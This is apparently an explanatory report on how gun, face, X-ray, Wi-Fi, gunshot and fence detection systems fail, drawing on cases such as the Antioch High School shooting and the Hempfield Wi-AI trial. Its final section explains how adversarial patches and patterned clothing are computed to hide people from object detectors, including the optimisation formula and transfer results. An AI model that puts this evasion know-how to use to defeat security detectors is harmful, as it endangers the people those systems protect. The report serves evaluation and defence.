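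Severity levels also do not mean the same thing from one test to the next. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) show in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that two standard software tools both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 but apply different amounts of it. They also note that defocus, movement and a camera's own smoothing produce blur with different structures, so a detector that withstands one may fail under another. A vendor's claim that its product is "robust to blur" therefore means little unless the vendor specifies the type and amount of blur.

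### What happens when something hides part of the gun?

A gun can be close, sharp and well lit but still mostly hidden. A hand around the grip covers nearly half of a small pistol, which leaves only three or four pixels of barrel in the shrunken 20-metre view. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025) lists two-handed grips and people standing in front of the gun among the main causes of missed weapons. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) adds that similar objects held at unusual angles make detection harder. A partly hidden gun is even harder to tell apart from other objects, because a barrel without a visible grip looks much like an umbrella or a power tool.

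Detectors often draw several boxes around one object, and many remove the duplicates by deleting any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. When people stand close together in a crowd, this step can also delete a correct box for a second person or object. At the edge of the picture, part of the gun is out of view, and someone walking past may be visible for only a few frames. A system that requires a detection to persist over more frames may then discard it.

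One response is to use the person's body as evidence, because people hold their arms distinctively when they aim a gun. Maligireddy and colleagues began with a detector trained on 400 images. Its average precision was 0.41 overall but only 0.15 on small objects, and it labelled a thermometer and a phone as guns. Their final system finds guns with a YOLO model and locates hands with separate software. It reports a threat if the distance between gun and hand is below a limit, such as half the width of the box drawn around the gun. The final detector scored 0.98 under a lenient standard for how closely that box must fit the gun, and 0.70 under a strict one.

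Body pose probably explains little of that gain. The researchers also changed the detector and added 9,000 training images between the two versions. The hand check runs after the model has found a gun, so it can reject a phone on a table but can't find a gun that the model missed. It can help indirectly, because filtering out more false findings lets a site use a lower threshold, as the researchers did to catch partly hidden guns. They still report missed threats when the software could locate only one point on the body. They also describe earlier work by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues that gives the hand region and the body pose to separate networks and combines their decisions. In principle, that design could recognise an armed stance when the gun is barely visible, though someone pointing a drill might look the same.

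Another response is to run several detectors on each frame, in the hope that some will catch guns that others miss. Jadhav, Karekar and colleagues (2025) combined four detectors in *Confidence-Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection*. Each used a different network for extracting features, and overlapping boxes were merged instead of deleted. Average precision rose from 0.814 for the best single model to 0.838 for the ensemble. That is a small gain for running four models, and the paper doesn't report results for partly hidden weapons separately.

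The best results came from giving each merged detection the highest of the four models' scores, after weighting the models by accuracy. In one example image, three models scored the same weapon at 0.81, 0.42 and 0.30, the fourth gave it no score, and the combination scored it at 0.81. This rule keeps a gun that only one good model finds, but it also keeps that model's false detections, even if the other three disagree.

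### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He also wounded another student, Antonyous Henin, and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's gun-detection software on some of its cameras, but the software raised no alert for his pistol. The district had approved a two-year contract with Omnilert in 2023, worth $1 million according to Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* (2025).

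The Nashville police's *Antioch High School shooting case investigative update* says that the student came from a nearby restroom and fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria. According to Axios' *Two killed in shooting at Antioch High School, including the shooter* (2025), the school's two police officers were elsewhere on campus and arrived after the shooting was over.

The district and the company explained the missed gun differently. The day after the shooting, district spokesperson Sean Braisted said the student had been too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon "was not visible" because of where the student and the gun were. In a CNN report from the following week, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa adds a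 third possibility, that the student didn't show the gun for long enough to trigger an alert.

Omnilert later gave a fuller account to WPLN News, the local public radio station. The company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. It also said that, as far as it knew, the student had kept the pistol hidden until he began shooting. When police arrived with guns drawn, the system raised alerts on several cameras, including the one in the cafeteria, which Omnilert cites as proof that the system was fully functional.

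The police alerts show that the camera, the software and the connection between them worked that day, but not that the system would have recognised a pistol where the student stood. The officers may have been closer, carried larger weapons or kept them in view for longer. The recorded video could settle much of the dispute. If the pistol never appears in the cafeteria camera's picture, Omnilert is right that the camera didn't capture it. If it appears at five or ten pixels across, the district is right that it was too far away for the system to detect. The school needs to know which happened to decide whether to turn its cameras, add more of them or buy better ones.

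On 1 May 2026 Henin sued Omnilert and System Integrations, Inc., a Tennessee company, in Davidson County Circuit Court. WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that Henin is suing Omnilert for product liability, negligent misrepresentation and violations of state consumer law, and System Integrations for negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. Henin's lawyers say Omnilert advertised that it could detect firearms before a shot is fired. They also say that after the shooting it removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added warnings about false alerts. When WPLN reported on the case, Omnilert had not answered the suit in court.

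Even a perfect detector might not have prevented the shooting. Fraser told CNN that in most cases the system starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon, including the time for a person to check the alert. If the pistol first came into view in the cafeteria, the response could have started after the last shot. It might still have brought help sooner, since CBS News reports that the shooting began at 11:09 and that someone called police at 11:11. Some attackers carry a rifle openly from the car park to the school door, and an alert in the car park could give the school time to lock the door. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union therefore went too far when he told CNN that such systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting because attackers usually hide a gun until just before they use it.

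The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added Evolv scanners in its middle and high schools.

### Face watch lists

Recognising a face takes far more detail than noticing a person. Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), written by the standard's project lead, Michael Meissner, says 500 pixels per metre is enough for most face-recognition software. That is about 80 pixels across a face 16 centimetres wide. A 1,920-pixel camera reaches that density only if its view is less than 4 metres wide, so a watch-list camera belongs at a door or a ticket gate. In the 20-metre view of the car park, the same face spans 15 pixels.

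Older installations may fall short of this without their owners knowing. The 2014 edition of the standard set its "identify" class at 250 pixels per metre, which Meissner traces to the resolution of analogue television. A system designed to that class has half the density he now recommends for face-recognition software. The new top class, at 1,500 pixels per metre, is based on the quality of passport photographs.

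Masks, angles and poor images can make it harder to match a face on camera to the stored photograph. A mask hides the nose and mouth. A turned or lowered head hides some features and changes the apparent shape of others, and a camera mounted near the ceiling sees many faces from above. Blur and noise erase the small differences that distinguish one person from another. These problems tend to move the numbers that the software computes for a wanted person's face away from those for the stored photograph, and the system misses that person once the gap exceeds the distance limit.

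False matches are less predictable. A mask may make a stranger look less like every stored photograph, which reduces false matches. But if the stored photographs are also blurred or taken from a high angle, the software can score two different people as similar because their images share the same faults. The greater danger is that an operator loosens the limit to recover missed faces, which also matches more strangers. Each passer-by is compared with every name on the list, so even a small error rate produces many false matches. If 100,000 people a day pass a list of 1,000 names and one comparison in a million is wrong, the system produces about 100 false matches a day. If loosening the limit makes errors ten times as common, it produces about 1,000.

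### Which remedies work?

Moving the camera is usually the most dependable remedy, because it provides detail that no software can restore later. Narrowing the view from 20 metres to 3 raises the pistol from six pixels to 43, even after the frame is shrunk. Doorways are the easiest places to cover this closely, but people often keep a gun hidden there and draw it in larger spaces such as cafeterias, where each camera covers more ground. A site therefore has to plan for both kinds of space, and use a dummy gun to check from the recorded picture that the detector can find it in the far corners of each room.

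The next remedy is better lighting, which reduces motion blur. With eight times as much light, a camera can shorten its exposure from 1/25 to 1/200 of a second without adding noise. The lamp's position matters as much as its brightness, because a lamp behind a person turns them into a silhouette, and a lamp beside the lens lights up fog or raindrops in front of the camera.

Processing the picture at full size keeps the 19 pixels that shrinking would reduce to six, but it takes about nine times as much computing per frame because the frame has three times as many pixels in each direction. The alternative is to add cameras. A school that wants 250 pixels per metre across a 20-metre cafeteria needs eight 1,920-pixel cameras if the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels, and three if it doesn't. The three full-size streams still take more than three times as much computing as the eight small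 ones. More pixels also give the detector more places to find something that isn't there, so the site has to measure false alerts again after the change. Full-size processing can't help if the camera's picture is poor. Gizmodo notes that a 2023 report by a US government laboratory questioned whether ZeroEyes' software could work with anything but high-quality images.

Training on degraded images teaches a detector to rely on features that survive the degradation, such as overall shape. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* credits the variety of a large training collection for its models' resistance to changes in lighting. But the training images have to include the faults found at the site. Maligireddy and colleagues varied the colour, brightness, size and angle of their training images, but their published settings include no added noise, motion blur or compression, and only 100 of their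 9,500 images came from real security cameras. Their score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a dark car park. Making a detector more robust can also reduce its accuracy in good conditions. The *COD10K-C* researchers' own model, RobustCODLite, scored 0.614 under motion blur, against ZoomNet's 0.523, and its score fell little in rain. On clean images, however, it scored 0.685, below SINet-v2's 0.734.

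Image enhancement, which uses software to brighten, sharpen or enlarge a picture before detection, is the least certain of these remedies. It can help a detector trained on clear pictures by making a dark frame more like those pictures. But a picture that looks better to people doesn't necessarily produce better detection, as Becker and colleagues note in their taxonomy.

Enlarging an image is even riskier, because many different objects can produce the same six pixels. Enlargement software based on a trained model fills in the detail that was most common in similar training pictures. It may draw a trigger guard on a phone and cause a false alert, or smooth a pistol into a phone and cause a missed detection. Both results look sharp, so a person checking the alert could mistake the invented detail for evidence. Reviewers should therefore see the original frame next to the enhanced one.

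## How do X-ray, radio, acoustic and fence sensors go wrong?

X-ray, radio, acoustic and fence sensors avoid some of a camera's problems because they don't depend on visible light. X-rays pass through a closed bag, radio waves pass through a coat, and a microphone works in the dark. But each of these sensors measures something simple, such as how much radiation gets through a bag or how hard a fence shakes, and very different objects can produce the same measurement.

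### X-ray baggage scanners

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through a bag and measures how much comes out the other side. If the beam passes through several items with thicknesses $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the intensity that remains is

$$I = I_0\, e^{-(\mu_1 t_1 + \mu_2 t_2 + \dots)}$$

where $I_0$ is the original intensity and each $\mu$ measures how strongly a material weakens the beam per unit of thickness. The terms simply add up, so the image contains no record of which item lay on top. In an ordinary photograph, a book in front of a knife hides it. In an X-ray image both remain, but they merge into a single darker shape.

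Most X-ray scanners measure at two beam energies, because metals and light materials such as plastic weaken the two beams in different proportions. Software uses these measurements to give each type of material its own colour. Two measurements are enough to estimate the material and thickness of a single item, but if two unknown items overlap, the software must estimate two materials and two thicknesses from the same two measurements. A thin steel blade under a thick stack of plastic can therefore appear in the colour of an intermediate material, such as aluminium.

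Dense items also reduce contrast. Suppose 10,000 X-ray particles reach the sensor through an empty part of the bag, a blade lets half the beam through, and a laptop lets a tenth through. On its own, the blade cuts the count by 5,000. Behind the laptop, it cuts the count by only 500, from 1,000 to 500. That difference is still about 16 times the random variation in the count, so noise alone doesn't hide the blade. The laptop's battery, screws and circuit boards are a bigger problem, because their edges make the blade's outline hard to pick out.

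Rotating an object changes its outline in the X-ray image. A kitchen knife lying flat has an obvious shape, but on its edge it appears as a dark line 2 millimetres wide, much like part of the bag's frame. With its point towards the beam, it appears as only a short dash. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) note in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* that most scanners in use take a single view. Computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many slices, gives more information but is slower and much more expensive.

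Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on six public collections of X-ray images. The table gives average precision for four of them, counting a detection as correct if its box has an overlap score of at least 0.5 with the labelled box, the usual minimum.

| Detector | Little or no overlap | Severe overlap | One item, easy | Deliberately hidden | Trained on another scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
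| YOLOv8 | 87.7% | 85.2% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 54.7% |
| YOLOv8 with an added module for overlap | 79.4% | 77.3% | 87.0% | 70.2% | 42.2% |
| YOLOv8 with a hybrid network | 91.9% | 89.4% | 91.2% | 80.3% | 58.8% |
| Co-DETR | 93.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 74.1% | 65.3% |

The first two columns of scores come from one collection, the next two from another and the last from a third, so only scores within a collection are directly comparable. Severe overlap lowered these detectors' scores by only one to three points, which suggests that training on cluttered bags helps a model handle much of the clutter. Deliberate hiding lowered them by 11 to 17 points. Someone who packs a bag to defeat the scanner can choose the densest cover and the angle that makes an item hardest to recognise, without computing a special shape to fool the detector.

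The module designed for overlapping items made the YOLOv8 detector worse in every column of the results. Cani and colleagues think the module, which its designers tested with older detectors, fits badly with this newer one. They also found that guns were among the easiest items to detect in one collection and among the hardest in another, so a vendor's detection rate for guns means little without a description of the bags used in the test.

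More recent detectors score higher on the easier collections. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision of 93.9% on SIXray, a collection of subway-station scans, and a detection rate of 93.9% when all prohibited items count as one category. Less than 1% of the original million SIXray scans show a prohibited item, but Cani and colleagues' version has only 11,401 images, roughly the number known to show one. A high score on images like these gives little indication of how often the detector would flag a bag with no prohibited item.

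### Changing the X-ray scanner

A detector can lose accuracy when a site replaces its scanner, even if passengers pack the same things, because scanners differ in their beam energies, sensors and colour tables. *XSeg* (2026), which introduces a collection of 98,644 images, reports that inconsistent colours across existing collections severely limit how well models work on new bags. Cani and colleagues also list wear as a cause, so images from a single machine may change over the years.

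The scores in the table's last column are low, but the study has no matching test on the original scanner, so they don't show how much of the loss the new scanner caused. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) gives a better indication, using the same three scanners. A detector trained on one scanner and tested on another had an average precision of 40.2%, averaged over all six pairings. Adapting a detector with the same basic network, using unlabelled images from the new scanner, raised the average to 56.4%. During adaptation, one copy of the model, the teacher, made predictions on lightly altered images, and another copy, the student, learned to match those predictions on heavily altered ones. At least 16 points of the shortfall were therefore recoverable without changing the hardware or labelling any new images.

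The gain was uneven. The score for knives rose from 16.5% to 41.4%, while the score for umbrellas fell from 85.2% to 77.1%. A stronger network raised the overall average to about 72%, though that network wasn't tested without adaptation. A site that changes scanners should retest each type of item, because a better average can hide a loss on one of them. Heidari and colleagues say the differences between scanners may not be apparent to people, so the site can't rely on staff to notice the problem.

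Hossain and colleagues try to train a detector that will work on scanners it hasn't seen. Their method sorts the training images into groups with similar backgrounds, treats each group as if it came from a different scanner, and penalises the model for relying on clues that work only in some groups. They prove that the model learns to ignore the background as the number of groups grows without limit, provided the groups differ only in background. Real scanners probably don't meet that condition, because they also change the colour and texture of the prohibited item. The groups may also reflect what people packed more than which scanner was used.

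### Radio sensing and the Hempfield trial

Metal reflects radio waves, the human body absorbs much of their energy, and cloth lets most of it through. A radio sensor can therefore respond to a gun under a coat, but it will also respond to a metal water bottle. The level of detail depends on the wavelength, which for ordinary Wi-Fi is about 12 centimetres at 2.4 gigahertz and 6 centimetres at 5 gigahertz. A 20-centimetre pistol is two to three wavelengths long, and its trigger guard is smaller than one wavelength. The waves also bounce off walls, doors and other people, so the receiver picks up a mixture of signals that changes whenever someone walks past.

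CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh company spun out of Carnegie Mellon University, built a weapon detector called Wi-AI on this principle. Small units near an entrance send out Wi-Fi signals and measure how people and their belongings reflect, bend and distort the signals. A model then looks for patterns typical of a gun. Chartiers Valley School District, near Pittsburgh, began testing the system in April 2025 and signed a five-year contract that October.

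Hempfield Area School District, also in western Pennsylvania, joined next. It already had ZeroEyes software on its cameras and OpenGate walk-through metal detectors. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that the school board approved an agreement on 8 December 2025 and that workers installed Wi-AI at five doorways of Hempfield Area High School later that month. Installation was free, and the monitoring fee was $60,000 a year for the first three years. Jamie Schmidt, the district's safety director, said the system appealed because it added a layer of protection without adding work for staff.

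CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the company's Wi-Fi gun-detection system had reached 95% accuracy with a 4% false-positive rate in laboratory tests. He acknowledged that people in a real school might use weapons or hiding methods that the model hadn't been trained on, and the company had not yet tested 3D-printed guns. In StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, Smith said CurvePoint had committed to 95% accuracy for its first group of schools and thought 99% was possible with more training. Schools would owe nothing if the system missed the agreed accuracy. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union called 99% "literally not possible" and challenged the company to pay for an independent evaluation. Smith replied that the product was still in testing and that he would be glad to discuss a review in April 2026.

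TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported on 18 November that the school had switched off Wi-AI, the system it was testing, after it kept confusing binders, metal water bottles and battery packs with weapons. The district had hoped that 95% accuracy would let Wi-AI become the school's main security system. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told WTAE, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." The district will get its money back, and Holtzman said it was open to testing the technology again.

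Smith said Hempfield was a site for testing and evaluation, "rather than an operational deployment". He blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency", and said the company was not supporting operational deployments and had no date for one. His description of Hempfield is fair, since the agreement was for a pilot and the company had set a standard to meet. But CurvePoint had expected to move beyond testing much sooner, and had aimed to have Chartiers Valley's system working by January 2026. As late as 29 September, The Bradford Era's *Guidance Center to add firearm detection technology* (2026) reported that a behavioural health centre in Bradford, Pennsylvania, would install the product.

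The environmental explanation is plausible, because a busy doorway has far more moving reflectors than a laboratory. It doesn't fully account for the items involved, though. Binders, bottles and battery packs all contain metal in pieces of roughly the size of a pistol, and would be hard to tell from one at these wavelengths even in an empty room. Smith had described the limit himself in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, where he reassured parents about privacy by saying the technology "just doesn't have that fine of detail". (Binders cause trouble for Evolv's scanners too. Another Pennsylvania district, Ambridge, told parents to keep metal objects at home, according to CBS News.)

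Even if it had performed as promised, the system would have been hard to use at a school entrance. Chartiers Valley superintendent Daniel Castagna said that 1,000 students arrive at a typical high school within 20 to 25 minutes. A 4% false-positive rate would mean 40 false alerts in that time, or one every 30 to 38 seconds. If "accuracy" meant the share of all students judged correctly, 95% accuracy would mean about 50 false alerts. CurvePoint's statements suggest that 95% was meant as a detection rate, but the contract for a system like this should define "accuracy".

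Hempfield has gone back to relying on older equipment. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reported in September that the district was spending $121,000 in federal grant money on OpenGate detectors for its five elementary schools. Those detectors also respond to harmless metal, but students pass through them one at a time, so staff at least know whom to check.

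### Gunshot microphones

Acoustic gunshot detectors listen for the sudden pressure wave from a gun's muzzle. Cities mount microphones on roofs and lamp posts, and software works out the location from the arrival times. A shot fired at position $x$ at time $t_0$ reaches microphone $i$, at position $s_i$, at time

$$t_i = t_0 + \frac{|x - s_i|}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. On a flat map there are three unknowns, two for position and one for time, so the software needs at least three microphones. Extra microphones show whether the arrival times agree.

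Buildings cause acoustic gunshot detectors to make errors in both location and identification. If a wall blocks the direct sound and a microphone picks up only an echo that has travelled 70 metres farther, the sound arrives a fifth of a second late, and the software places the shot too far from that microphone. Echoes also stretch a sharp bang into a longer rumble, and high frequencies fade faster than low ones with distance, so gunshots, fireworks and backfiring engines sound more alike after crossing several streets. Detectors can also miss a real shot if traffic, wind or construction noise drowns it out, if it is fired indoors behind thick walls, or if a silencer makes it quieter.

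Staff at ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system in the United States, listen to recordings before they alert the police, so audits of its alerts measure the software and the reviewers together. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The share is 10.9% if alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded.

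New York City's comptroller published a similar audit in 2024. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13%. They classed 771 as unconfirmed, meaning they found no evidence either way, and 47 as unfounded. The audit also found that the system met its 90% target for avoiding missed shootings in almost all boroughs. That target is easier to meet than it sounds, because police can count a missed shooting only if they learn about it some other way.

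SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects to treating unconfirmed alerts as false, because police may arrive after everyone has left, witnesses may refuse to talk, and a revolver leaves no spent casings on the ground. The company instead cites an accuracy of 97%, which a consultancy it hired calculated from errors that police departments reported.

The objection is reasonable, because a shot that hits nobody can easily leave no trace. That makes 13% closer to a minimum for precision than an estimate of it. But the company's figure is closer to a maximum, because an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell that the noise was a firework, and so has no error to report. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two. A city could narrow the range by thoroughly investigating a random sample of alerts, including searching for cartridges and checking nearby video. The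 lower figure still matters to the police, because about seven in eight responses that month ended without a confirmed shooting, whatever the noises were.

### Fences and open ground

A fence sensor measures vibration, usually with small motion sensors or a cable attached to the wire. Someone climbing or cutting the fence shakes it, but so do wind, hail, branches and deer. Loose panels cause more false alerts because they rattle even in light wind. Raising the threshold on a windy night reduces false alerts but makes the sensor more likely to miss a careful climber. An intruder who uses a ladder or digs underneath may hardly touch the fence.

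Radar and microwave sensors cover the ground beyond the fence by measuring reflected or interrupted radio waves. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance. An animal that reflects a hundredth as much as a person returns an equally strong echo at about a third of the distance, so a fox at 30 metres can match a person at 95. A radar that measures distance can correct for this, but a fox still resembles a crawling person. Tall grass and moving branches also reflect the waves, while a ditch or a fold in the ground can hide someone from the beam. Thermal sensors can miss a person on a summer evening, when the ground may be as warm as the person's clothes.

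The security industry calls an alarm with a known harmless cause, such as wind or a fox, a nuisance alarm, and often reserves "false alarm" for one with no apparent cause. This report counts both as false alerts. Guarded sites specify both a detection rate and a limit on nuisance alarms, because a supplier could meet either requirement alone by turning the sensitivity all the way up or down. An invented but typical specification would require each fence zone to detect at least 90% of climbers, with 95% confidence, and raise no more than one nuisance alarm a day.

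The confidence requirement determines how many test climbs the site needs. If the sensor detected only 90% of climbers, the chance of it detecting 29 out of 29 would be $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. A perfect score in 29 climbs is therefore enough to claim with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%. If the sensor misses one climber, the site needs 46 climbs to make the same claim. The tests should include slow and careful climbs, since a sensor that detects 29 clumsy climbers may miss a skilled one.

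Nuisance alarms take longer to measure. A count from a quiet week in June would miss the alarms caused by November gales, so the site has to count through several seasons, at the same sensitivity it used for the test climbs. Even one nuisance alarm a day per zone adds up to 7,300 a year at a site with 20 zones. Some sites filter them out by adding a different type of sensor to the same stretch of fence, though this has trade-offs.

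### Which errors can more training data reduce?

More data helps when the sensor's measurements distinguish a threat from a harmless object but the model hasn't learned the difference. The clearest case is a change of scanner. The new machine's images still showed the knives, and Heidari and colleagues more than doubled the score for knives using only unlabelled images. More data can also partly solve the problem of ordinary clutter in bags. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) describes a method that generates artificial prohibited items and blends another object from the bag over them, because items that look too clear could teach the detector to expect an easy view. Recordings of local fireworks, or of a particular fence in high wind, could help in the same way.

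More data does not help when a threat and a harmless object give the same measurement. If a pistol and a water bottle distort a Wi-Fi signal identically, a model can only alert on both or ignore both. Similarly, a gunshot drowned out by traffic sounds the same as traffic alone, and a climber who never shakes the fence gives the same reading as no climber. These errors call for a different measurement, such as a second X-ray view, a shorter radio wavelength or a microphone closer to the street.

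Most real failures fall somewhere between a lack of training data and a limit of the sensor. A buyer can find out where by asking how the error rates changed as the training data grew. If doubling the data still cuts errors noticeably, more may be worth collecting. If the errors have levelled off, a better model might still help, but the sensor is the more likely limit. Smith said in 2025 that Wi-AI "just needs more training", but nearly a year at Hempfield didn't bring it close to 95%. That suggests the sensor is the limit, though only CurvePoint's records of how accuracy changed with the amount of training data could settle it.

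Gunshot detection is also difficult because the training labels are uncertain. Labeling every unconfirmed alert as harmless teaches the model to ignore some real shots, while labeling them all as gunfire teaches it to report fireworks. Test shots at known times and places provide reliable labels for guns, but developers also need recordings of fireworks and engines from the same streets, with someone there to confirm what made the noise.

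## How can an object be made to fool a detector?

The errors described so far come mostly from sensors that lose information and from harmless things that resemble threats. An adversarial object is designed to cause the same errors. A computer searches for a pattern or shape that will fool the detector, and this search is effective because it uses the same mathematics that trained the detector.

### The search for a pattern

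Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce its errors on fixed images. An attacker can use a similar process to increase errors by adjusting the pattern on an object while leaving the weights unchanged. At each step, software calculates how making each point of the pattern slightly lighter or darker would change the detector's confidence score. It then changes every point in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats.

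A pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working when the camera angle or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by simulating many views and optimising the average result. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied the idea to a flat patch that works in any scene. Adapted to hiding a person from a detector, their formula is

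$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\ l \sim L,\ t \sim T}\left[s\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)\right]$$

where

- $p$ is a candidate pattern and $p^*$ is the best one;
- $x$ is an image from a collection $X$ of scenes with people in them;
- $l$ is a position for the pattern, from a range $L$;
- $t$ is a change in the pattern's appearance, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness, from a range $T$;
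- $A$ is the step that applies the change and pastes the pattern into the image;
- $s$ is the detector's confidence score for the person in the finished image.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random choices of $x$, $l$ and $t$, the conditions an attacker can't control. The operator $\arg\min$ picks the pattern with the lowest average from those the attacker could choose.

Suppose a detector normally scores a person at 0.9. One pattern cuts the score to 0.1 in one view out of ten but has no effect in the other nine, so the average is 0.82. Another cuts it to 0.4 in all ten views. The search selects the second pattern because its average is lower. That pattern hides the wearer in every view if the detection threshold is 0.7, but in none if it is 0.3. Raising the threshold to reduce false alerts therefore also makes hiding easier.

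Athalye and colleagues demonstrated their method with a 3D-printed turtle, choosing "rifle" at random as the false label. An image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints and recognised it as a turtle in only two. The researchers also found that an object's appearance generally has to be changed more to fool a classifier from a wider range of views, and larger changes tend to be easier for people to notice.

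### Why can a small patch hide a whole person?

Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put their patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think this happens because a classifier must assign one label to a scene of several objects, so it learns to detect the most striking one. Their patch was more striking to the network than any real object, and it worked far better than a picture of an actual toaster.

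The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that can make a detector miss every object, wherever the patch appears in the image. Some researchers had expected a detector to misread only the patch itself, for example by reporting a toaster there, and still find everything else. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which proposes a defence, also considers patches on the target, close to it and far away from it.

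A patch some distance from an object can still fool a detector because the score for one box depends on much of the surrounding picture. In a simplified case, suppose the score depends on the total evidence from 100 regions, each of which normally adds 0.05. The total is 5, which a standard formula converts to a confidence of 0.99. Covering ten regions with blank cardboard lowers the total by only 0.5, and the confidence stays at about 0.99. But if a computed pattern makes each of those ten regions contribute −0.7, the total falls to −2.5 and the confidence to 0.08. Real networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, but ordinary training does little to limit how much an unfamiliar pattern in one region can affect the score.

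*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that patterns can fool a detector. Some patterns draw the network's response towards themselves, which tends to produce false detections. Others weaken its response to a person's features, such as local shapes, across the whole body. Huang and colleagues argue that the second approach lowers the detector's score more steadily as the person moves.

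### Hiding and appearing attacks

The formula above describes a hiding attack, which causes missed alerts. In an appearing attack, the attacker causes false alerts by searching for a pattern that raises the score for a person or a gun where there is none. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) physically tested both types against the 2018 detector YOLOv3, using phone video of real stop signs and printed posters.

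The hiding attack worked better at long range and the appearing attack at short range. Hiding succeeded in 89% of frames on average at 20 to 25 metres, but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres. A distant sign is already hard to detect, so a smaller effect is enough to hide it. An appearing attack needs the camera to record the pattern clearly, and it worked in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. Poor images therefore tend to make hiding easier and false alerts harder to cause.

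A successful hiding attack gives the operator nothing to notice. An appearing attack is obvious, but it can wear out the staff who respond to alerts. If an object in view of one camera triggers an alert every five minutes, staff have 96 extra alerts to check in an eight-hour day, and they may start to ignore that camera or switch it off.

An attack meant to hide something from a detector can also cause false alerts. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang et al., 2019) describes patches optimised only to stop a detector from finding real faces. The patches came to look like faces, and the detector reported them as such. An operator would still have received an alert, but with a box in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues later designed patches that hid faces about as well without causing these false detections.

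### What does the attacker need to know?

Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has the detector's design and weights, and "black-box" if not. A white-box attacker can calculate directly how each change to the pattern affects the score. A black-box attacker has two main options.

One way is to query the detector many times. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023) describes a method that shows the detector one candidate after another, using each response to improve the next, until the detector no longer detects the person. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it requires a response to every attempt, which a security checkpoint is unlikely to provide. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *X-Adv*, a study of baggage scanners, that inspectors won't let someone test the system repeatedly.

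The second option is to design the object on a substitute detector and hope it transfers to the real one. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes such an attacker, who has full knowledge of one person detector but expects the patch to work on others. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) systematically studied transfer between detectors, testing printed posters and clothes as well as digital images.

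How well an object transfers to other detectors depends heavily on the substitute model used to design it. In Zhao and colleagues' indoor tests, hiding patterns designed on Faster R-CNN fooled four other detectors in 86% to 99% of frames, while patterns designed on YOLOv3 succeeded in only 21% to 72%. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) digitally tested clothing designed on YOLOv8 against other models. The clothing succeeded in 97% of images on one detector, 76% on another and 63% on the recent YOLO26. Keeping a model secret therefore gives a site some protection, but the site can't tell how much without testing.

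### From a printed patch to patterned clothing

The first well-known attack on person detection was a printed patch that a person holds in front of the body. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed it with full knowledge of YOLOv2 and tested it by pasting it into photographs of pedestrians. They counted only people whom the detector had found in the original photographs, so the detection rate started at 100%. Their best patch lowered it to 26%, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 87%. Most of the effect therefore came from the computed pattern, not from covering part of the body.

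A less effective version came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. They reported that it generally worked well when held in the right position, but gave no success rate. Their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

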